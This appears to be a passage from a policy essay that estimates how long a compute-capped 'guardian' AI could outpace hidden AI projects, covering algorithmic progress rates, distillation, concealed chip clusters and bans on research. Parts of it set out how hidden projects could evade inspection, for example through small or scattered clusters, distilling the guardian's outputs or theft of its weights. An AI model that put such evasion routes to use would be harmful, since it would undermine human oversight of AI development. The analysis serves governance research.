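To check his figures, Byrnes uses the comparison behind ControlAI's example of GPT-2. The 73-dollar equivalent is nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Its training cost is about a 600th of what GPT-2's was seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests one way to divide up the saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
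|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better core methods | 5 |
| Better use of hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Only the core methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Their gains multiply to a factor of 40, which gives a yearly rate (g) of 1.7 over seven years. Including better use of hardware raises the factor to 100 and the yearly rate to 1.9. METR (2026) gives a similar total for a related project. It reports that, by some measures, NanoGPT has become 700 times more efficient since GPT-2.

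These catch-up figures are much lower than Scher's, but the division into factors is a guess, and GPT-2's level is low. Most developers have spent the past seven years trying to build far more capable systems, so the compute needed for GPT-2's abilities may have fallen more slowly than the compute needed for GPT-4's.

An online reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that he leaves out too much. It lists many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including Muon, a training method that may give a twofold gain by itself. One of the study's researchers answered that they knew about them but had set out to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023.

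The reply also cites Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. On a common-sense test, it matched two families of open models from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data was probably better, since it included about 20 times as much text from books. He also noted that Gopher was the oldest of these models, so its lower compute use is hard to read as evidence of progress over time.

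### Whitfill's correction for bias

Differences between developers complicate any estimate of progress over time that is based on released models, as Gopher illustrates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result in either direction.

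If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, statistical estimates of progress will be too low, because they count some of the methods' effect as an effect of data. The estimates will be too high if those developers use less data because they need less. Parker Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. In simulations with a true improvement of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 per cent.

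The loss equation gives some reason to think the more likely error is an overestimate of progress in using data. The rate of that progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, the benefit of more data. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the study's statistical estimate is about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the study divided by a number about nine times too small, so its rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this only a first-pass estimate, because the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

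If the correction applied in full to compute, the halving time would rise from 8 months to 6 years, and a guardian's thousandfold lead would last about 60 years instead of 6.6. But the GPT-2 comparison counts strongly against so large a correction. With a 6-year halving time, the compute needed to match GPT-2 would have fallen only about 2.2-fold in seven years, whereas even Byrnes's figures imply a 40-fold fall.

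### A best guess of tenfold a year

Anson Ho, lead author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and joint first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for his own work. He still concluded that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, because different methods give estimates in that range and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a yearly fall of 2- to 5-fold.

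Ho's best guess for g across all stages of training is 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. His figure is higher than the older estimates mainly because they leave out most of the progress made after pre-training. Anthropic has informally put this later progress at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain in pre-training would give a g of 9.

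He also finds his own figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough for that. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data and some from methods that work better at larger scales. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's research, includes no later estimate of the yearly rate.

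For a guardian with a thousandfold lead over a project with constant chips, a g of 10 gives a cap lifetime of 3 years, and Ho's interval gives lifetimes from 1.8 to 10 years. The table applies the same calculation to each estimate. Some of the ranges in brackets are statistical intervals, while others show how far the results varied between methods.

| Source | What the figure measures | Years covered | Yearly fall in compute | Life of a thousandfold lead |
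|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Catching up with AlexNet at image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition, from a statistical model | Up to 2022 | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) | 7.5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | 6.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Many tests combined, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 3.9 years |
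| Ho and colleagues, appendix | Catching up within narrow bands of capability | Up to 2025 | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 3 years |
| Scher, for MIRI | Catching up with fixed scores on one index | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Byrnes, core methods | Learning methods alone, after the transformer | 2018–2026 | At most about 1.3-fold | 26 years or more |
| Byrnes, nanochat | Catching up with GPT-2, without cheaper hardware | 2019–2026 | 1.9-fold | 10.5 years |
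| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Personal judgement, all stages of training | Early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3 years |

All these figures come from a large, open and fast-growing field, in which thousands of researchers publish their methods and many companies release models that anyone can study. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data and related work. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues think this growth, more than new methods, may explain most of the measured progress. A guardian that restricted large training runs would change these conditions, so we can't assume that any of these rates would continue.

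The rate could also continue with far fewer people than the field now employs. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to a public contest to train a NanoGPT model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work. At that pace, a threefold gain would take about 1,750 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that the estimate is highly uncertain. The model is also tiny and trains in less than two minutes, and the contestants can draw on everything the rest of the field publishes.

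## How much of the gain reaches a small hidden project

A hidden project may be stuck with the chips it started with, so it could miss any measured progress that depends on increasing training compute. Ho and colleagues could not use test scores to check for this dependence because they had too few early models whose training compute differed by large factors. Gundlach and colleagues tested for it experimentally in their study of the origin of algorithmic progress.

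### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler equivalent. They measured each newer component's compute-equivalent gain at a fixed loss.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
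| A newer way of marking each word's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Going from an LSTM, the older design, to the modern transformer cut compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. For the changes made after the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's importance. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers could overstate the fall in R in the same way.

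They then included published estimates for three things they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs (about 2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The combined gain was 75.8-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for the period up to 2023.

A gain of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023 works out to less than about 1.5-fold a year. If g were that low for a hidden project with constant chips, a thousandfold lead would last more than 16 years, compared with 6.6 years at the usual estimate of 2.8.

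### Why the transformer gains more at scale

To find the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, which no model can reduce below 1.9. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss above 1.9 falls as the training compute, C, grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with older versions of four components had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer versions hardly changed α.

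The scaling exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so to match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold for the weaker models to 29-fold for the stronger ones. Extrapolating the curves to the largest compute budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage.

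The other scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind showed that both should grow at about the same rate. Following Kaplan's rule wastes little compute at the scales his team tested and more at larger ones.

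Gundlach and colleagues put these pieces together for a typical large training run in 2023, of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The researchers conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most from better algorithms.

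Suppose somebody had built a capped guardian with a thousandfold lead in the LSTM era. A hidden project that could use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have gained about 1,300-fold from the two scale-dependent changes and overtaken it. A project limited to runs as small as those in the first set of experiments would have gained about 8-fold and remained more than a hundredfold behind.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

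The models in these experiments had at most 30 million parameters. The largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller, holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain.

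Tuning is another weakness. Many teams have worked out how to scale up transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that the regular curves researchers rely on extend to very small models, but only when each model is fully tuned. It describes small experiments as useful for comparing model designs but much less useful for predicting the effects of different training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

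Their study also stops at 2023, before developers began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gain from this training probably depends on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought cites one study that estimates 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with scale. Filtering out poor training text may instead favour a small project. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce, while developers with enough compute did best to keep all the text.

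Gundlach and colleagues have already revised these figures once. An earlier version of their study put the transformer's advantage at 91-fold for 2017 budgets, rather than 77-fold, and Forethought's estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months at constant compute rests on that version.

### A small run is much smaller than a small project

The total gain of under 100-fold applies to training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can complete in about a second. Even a hidden project with a few dozen chips could, within a year, exceed the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues find a 3,360-fold gain. That gain works out at 2.1-fold a year, so it would be dangerous for a guardian's operators to plan around 1.5-fold.

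A small hidden project could get most of the gain from future scale-dependent methods. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a model starts small and grows during training. Its estimated gain over ordinary training is 1.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. On the same trend, a hidden project with 10²⁴ FLOP would get about 2.4-fold and a developer with 10²⁷ about 3.3-fold. The project's gain is smaller, but not by enough to protect a guardian whose own methods don't improve.

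Scale dependence also suggests that progress will slow once budgets stop growing. Forethought concludes that a firm limit on training compute would hold longer than MIRI's treaty assumes, and that a research ban would be less necessary as a result. It also warns that if each level of compute makes different methods worth using, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers, or a guardian, will find at the levels they have now reached.

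Hidden projects might also struggle to discover such methods. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an idea that will be valuable at scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. A project that can't run large experiments would then depend on experiments run by others.

That isn't always so. The contest to train a tiny NanoGPT model produced the training method Muon, which Moonshot, a Chinese company, later used for its large model Kimi K2. *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that briefly held the record, reports that the contest's training time on eight H100s has fallen 28-fold, from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds. The contest began only in 2024, so cheap experiments are still producing quick progress, at least in training time.

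Part of that progress came from using the chips better rather than from better methods. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the changes behind each record. Over the first eight records, the time fell about 4.2-fold, from 45 minutes to 10.8. Sharing Muon's extra work among the chips and installing newer software account for a factor of about 1.3. The remaining factor of 3.3 came mostly from new methods and better tuning, including some tuning that the first version had lacked. Aster's contribution, a saving of 1.6 seconds, came entirely from more efficient code.

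### Followers with less compute

Companies with far less compute than the leaders provide a more realistic test than models trained in seconds. Many of them publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was, on average, about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up if its score is within statistical error of the closed model's. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

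More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. For hacking and computer security skills, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

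These lags are probably underestimates, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. It suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer still. The leading companies also do not release some of their best models, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

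Even a ten-month lag is short for developers with so much less compute. In January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and which scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 150.0 and took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. If it is right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute.

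*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by the whole field and techniques particular to each company. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. The least compute any major developer had used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10²³·¹ FLOP to 10²¹·⁴. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

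A 50-fold fall in two years is about 7-fold a year, and it happened at budgets within reach of a modest hidden cluster. This is the best evidence against concluding from Gundlach and colleagues' results that small projects are sure to progress slowly. But the score is only 15 per cent on a multiple-choice test, after correcting for guesses, and the most efficient small models may have done well partly because they were trained for such tests.

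Efficiency also varied widely between developers. Among the large companies, DeepSeek got an estimated 2.3 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer, the lowest estimate, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much, the highest. A hidden project might lack the skills and private techniques of the guardian's developers. If it got a tenth as much from its compute as they would, it would need another 2.1 years to catch up at a g of 3.

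All these followers can also learn from the stronger models that the leaders keep building, and a guardian would put a stop to those.

### Copying needs something to copy

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a company could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies invent faster, since the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay for the best researchers. Copying methods helps both sides, because the leaders read the smaller companies' papers too. Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, favours the follower most. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably less than tenfold if the follower wants the full range of the leader's abilities.

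In the original form of distillation, a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. These carry more information than the text alone. A company that can use a rival's model only through a website usually sees just the finished text, but it can still train its own model on that text.

A small hidden project may not need much data from a stronger model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, or around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from the most advanced ones. So few examples can be enough because the student model already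 has most of the knowledge it needs and is learning how to use it.

Distillation can save a lot of compute when a good teacher already exists. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter teacher that took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Training its 4-billion-parameter student took 2 × 10²² FLOP, and generating the teacher's predictions took another 1.4 × 10²². The developers reused those predictions for two smaller students. The students were competitive with other models of their size that had taken 2 to 10 times as much compute, but this does not mean they matched the teacher.

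Smaller students lose more of their teacher's ability. The smallest student that DeepSeek trained from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3, and 28.9 per cent on harder competition problems, against R1's 79.8. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. It also notes that strong reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower would still have to do much of that training itself.

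In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to make one student does better to train the student directly. With enough compute and data, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation.

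A hidden project therefore can't count on distillation to surpass every existing AI system. Students did sometimes outperform their teachers in these experiments, but a project that trained its own stronger teacher would already have done what the guardian was meant to prevent.

A hidden project trying to match the guardian can use the guardian itself as the teacher. A guardian that answered questions, wrote software and gave medical advice for billions of people would give hidden projects a vast supply of training text, while one that spoke only to its operators would provide almost none. Designers therefore have to weigh how useful the guardian is to the public against how easily others can copy it. They could limit what copying could achieve by having weaker models deal with the public. Neither restricting access nor using weaker models would help if somebody stole the guardian's weights.

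Models already in circulation are harder to deal with. If a guardian were no better than the best closed models of December 2026, anyone could download a model about three months behind it. At the recent pace of the frontier, with compute growing about fourfold a year and efficiency perhaps threefold, a three-month lead amounts to less than a factor of two in effective compute. Unless the guardian started well ahead of the best open-weight model, it would begin with hardly any lead, however few chips the hidden projects had.

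Once the guardian's cap took effect, no better teacher models would appear. A project might still get a several-fold saving from the guardian's outputs and older models, but only once. At a g of 3, a fivefold saving would shorten the cap's lifetime by about a year and a half. Today's followers benefit again from each new generation of leading models, so some of the catch-up progress in published estimates would disappear under a guardian. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models to distillation, so the gains from running more copies of a guardian might also shrink.

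A project can copy methods without a stronger teacher. After DeepMind announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, knowing only the general outline of the design. According to Epoch AI, the team trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, and it scored 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. A guardian's existence would similarly encourage hidden projects.

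### What a concealed cluster could train

The companies that follow the leaders closely are small only compared with the leaders. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon can hire openly, rent data centres and buy thousands of chips. MIRI estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s needs 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, the cluster would take more than 11 years to train Kimi K2.5.

MIRI's calculation assumes that the chips run at about their peak speed. The table assumes a one-year run at 40 per cent of peak, a speed more typical of real training. The last three columns give the cap lifetime for a guardian that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, if the project never gets more chips.

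| Hidden H100s | Compute in one year (FLOP) | Existing model with similar training compute | T if g = 1.5 | T if g = 3 | T if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | Llama 2-13B (2023) | 21 years | 7.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (2024) | 16 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Qwen3-Max (2025) | 11 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | about twice GPT-5 (2025) | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

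The models give a sense of scale. A project using today's methods would get a much better model than Llama 2-13B from the same compute. The scores of 2026 models suggest that 1,000 hidden chips are already enough to train a model close to the frontier of a year earlier, if the project is as skilled as a company like Moonshot.

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 chips. If a guardian could reliably find clusters of that size but missed clusters of 100, it would gain about two years at a g of 3. New ways of training across scattered sites would erode that gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such methods and distillation have already made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities.

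A hidden project could not spend all its compute on the final training run. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If a hidden project used three-quarters of its compute for experiments, it would take about 15 months longer to catch up at a g of 3. A project that could follow detailed published recipes would be delayed less.

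A small hidden project would also gain little by running its chips for many years, as long as methods kept improving. A project that waits before it starts can use better methods but has less time to train. In a simple model where methods improve by a factor of g each year, a project that starts after s years and finishes after t years has effective compute proportional to gˢ × (t − s), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/ln g years. The best length is about 5 months if g is 10, 11 months if it is 3, and two and a half years if it is 1.5. MIRI's two-year run on 16 chips would therefore make sense only if g were below about 1.65.

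Slower algorithmic progress would make long training runs more worthwhile for a hidden project, which would offset a little of the guardian's gain from the slowdown. But longer runs would be easier to catch, because each extra month gives the guardian more time to notice a building that draws power around the clock. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might not stay hidden.

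## Whether algorithmic research can be suppressed, and at what cost

Suppression is meant to cut hidden projects off from other people's discoveries. A guardian has to control chips anyway, so the simplest way to stop those discoveries would be to limit compute so tightly that researchers could not run their experiments.

### Whether limiting compute would slow research

Peter Barnett of MIRI looked for evidence on whether algorithmic research can be suppressed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many would still have been possible under different compute limits.

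About half of the algorithmic advances studied would still have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about the same share under a limit of eight H100 chips. The transformer would have been possible under either limit. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. All the experiments together took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day.

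Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop. Eight of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could test them briefly without training a whole model. Some of the eight still needed many chips at once, so a limit on hardware would have blocked them even though a limit on operations would not. The eight matter less to a guardian than the others because they raise B, the compute a project gets from its chips, but don't change R.

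The estimates in the paper's appendix add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all 36 innovations. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform that many operations in about 14 months. But the total covers only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas, early exploration and most of the later work that confirmed a method at larger scales. If the omitted work used nine times as much compute as the published experiments, the same chips would need about 12 years to do both.

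The compute used to develop each new innovation has also grown, by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that took almost no operations. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a limit below those levels might slow research noticeably. But the trend may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed, since those with more hardware ran bigger experiments. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller experiments and drop weak ideas sooner.

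Barnett adds that strict limits on compute might push researchers towards methods that are cheap to develop and most useful for systems trained with little compute. A hidden project could use those methods, so the limits could make the remaining research more dangerous to a guardian. DeepSeek, which worked under American restrictions on chip exports, developed five of the 17 innovations he found in its model. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, which may inflate that share.

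The list also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after pre-training. In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need a lot of compute to find out which ones work at scale. A compute limit would therefore slow the search for gains that depend on scale more than the search for other gains. He considers eight H100s effectively undetectable, so inspectors could not count on stopping smaller experiments.

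### Watching the researchers

Governments could instead ban the research itself, as Article VIII of MIRI's treaty does. Article IX sets out how they would check compliance. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it now, track where those people are employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

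The difficulty depends on how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
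| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

They reached the figure of 5,000 by counting 2,708 contributors credited on six well-known models and adding an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. For the smallest group, they cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop a leading model.

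Monitoring more people would bring more innocent people under suspicion. If one in every thousand people monitored were falsely accused each year, monitoring 5,000 people would lead to five false accusations a year, and monitoring ten million would lead to 10,000.

Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, so auditors in the right companies would have seen most of them. Universities produced the other seven, including AdamW (the training rule that Gundlach and colleagues tested) and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute a central part of the transformer). A ban that covered only companies would probably push more of the work into universities.

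In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. He adds that inspectors would have trouble tracking researchers who moved to countries that refuse monitoring. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of its classified research too, even if it has nothing to hide.

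The treaty gives inspectors limited powers against such a government. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. No country has to accept more than 20 a year. A guardian might not need that consent, but its designers would have to decide whether to let it inspect any laboratory it chose.

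In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. His later paper lists 28 possible verification methods and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering as the most promising against secret projects. Whistleblowers are more likely in larger teams. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a project in a given year, a team of 50 would have about a 64 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a team of five about 10 per cent.

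#### How much research would have to stop

A ban could slow research even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative.

The effect on g depends on how much progress the lost researchers would have made. If each contributed independently, the logarithm of g would fall in proportion to the number of researchers. If many duplicated one another's work, it would fall by less, perhaps with the square root of that number. The table applies both assumptions to a case where the guardian has a thousandfold lead, g was originally 3, and the hidden projects' chips stay constant.

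| Research effort that continues | T if progress is proportional to effort | T if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 63 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 630 years | 63 years |

If hidden projects' chips improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, none of these lifetimes would exceed 17 years.

The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes hidden projects learn everything the remaining researchers discover. People who break a ban have good reason to keep their results to themselves. But the researchers who keep working might be the most able and determined. METR estimates that one skilled person could achieve a threefold gain in the NanoGPT contest in about a year, which suggests that a few of them could make substantial progress, at least while they can build on everyone else's published work.

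An early failure would also be hard to correct, since Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### How earlier restrictions on knowledge turned out

MIRI's researchers cite earlier restrictions to show that governments and scientists have limited dangerous research before. Such restrictions have a mixed record of success.

Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The main legal test came in 1979, when a magazine, The Progressive, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the law violates the right to free speech,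 and Scher thinks the law's constitutionality is still ambiguous.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the leak was not a disaster. The main obstacle for everyone else is getting the kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, whatever has been published about its design. Preventing the spread of AI would depend much more on secrecy, because each new method reduces the compute that a project needs.

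Cryptography is a closer comparison, since its methods are mathematical and anyone with a computer can use them. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption as military equipment and controlled its export. It imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptographic patents over the decades. These controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products for years, but people could still get it. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad.

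Secrecy within a single organisation didn't stop outsiders from finding the same method either. British government mathematicians devised a working form of public-key encryption in 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics published an equivalent system in 1977. If a guardian confiscated a new training method, somebody else would probably find it eventually.

The courts also began to favour the cryptographers. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, persuaded an appeals panel that code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it does not bind other judges. An American law against publishing AI algorithms would face the same free-speech argument.

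Biologists have been more willing to restrain themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The guidelines held, and regulators relaxed most of them over the following decade as the feared accidents did not happen. But the scientists wanted their field to continue safely, whereas a ban on making AI more efficient would require researchers to give up a central part of their work, perhaps for decades.

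In 2014, the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Scher notes that this was a pause in public money rather than a ban on the research. A similar pause would have little effect on AI research, because private companies pay for most of it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which Scher also mentions, in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had renounced. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspections, unlike MIRI's treaty, but a secret programme of algorithmic research could be far smaller and would need no dangerous germs.

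None of these restrictions permanently stopped a line of research that was cheap, useful and widely understood. Several delayed such research by years, which may be enough for a guardian meant to last a decade. They are weaker evidence of what a guardian with worldwide surveillance could achieve, since no government has had such surveillance.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers can reveal research only when people do it, and research needs fewer people each year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of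 four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers use up to 23,000 dollars' worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to the work. So for now, a hidden project would need skilled people. But if agents made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, a ban that removed nine-tenths of the researchers might not slow progress at all.

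Scher expects the main change to come when AI systems can do the research alone. A secret project would then need only chips, rather than both chips and experts, and would have no staff who could defect or report it. Barnett adds that running such a system could drive rapid algorithmic progress with far fewer chips than it took to train.

#### Whether software can improve quickly on fixed compute

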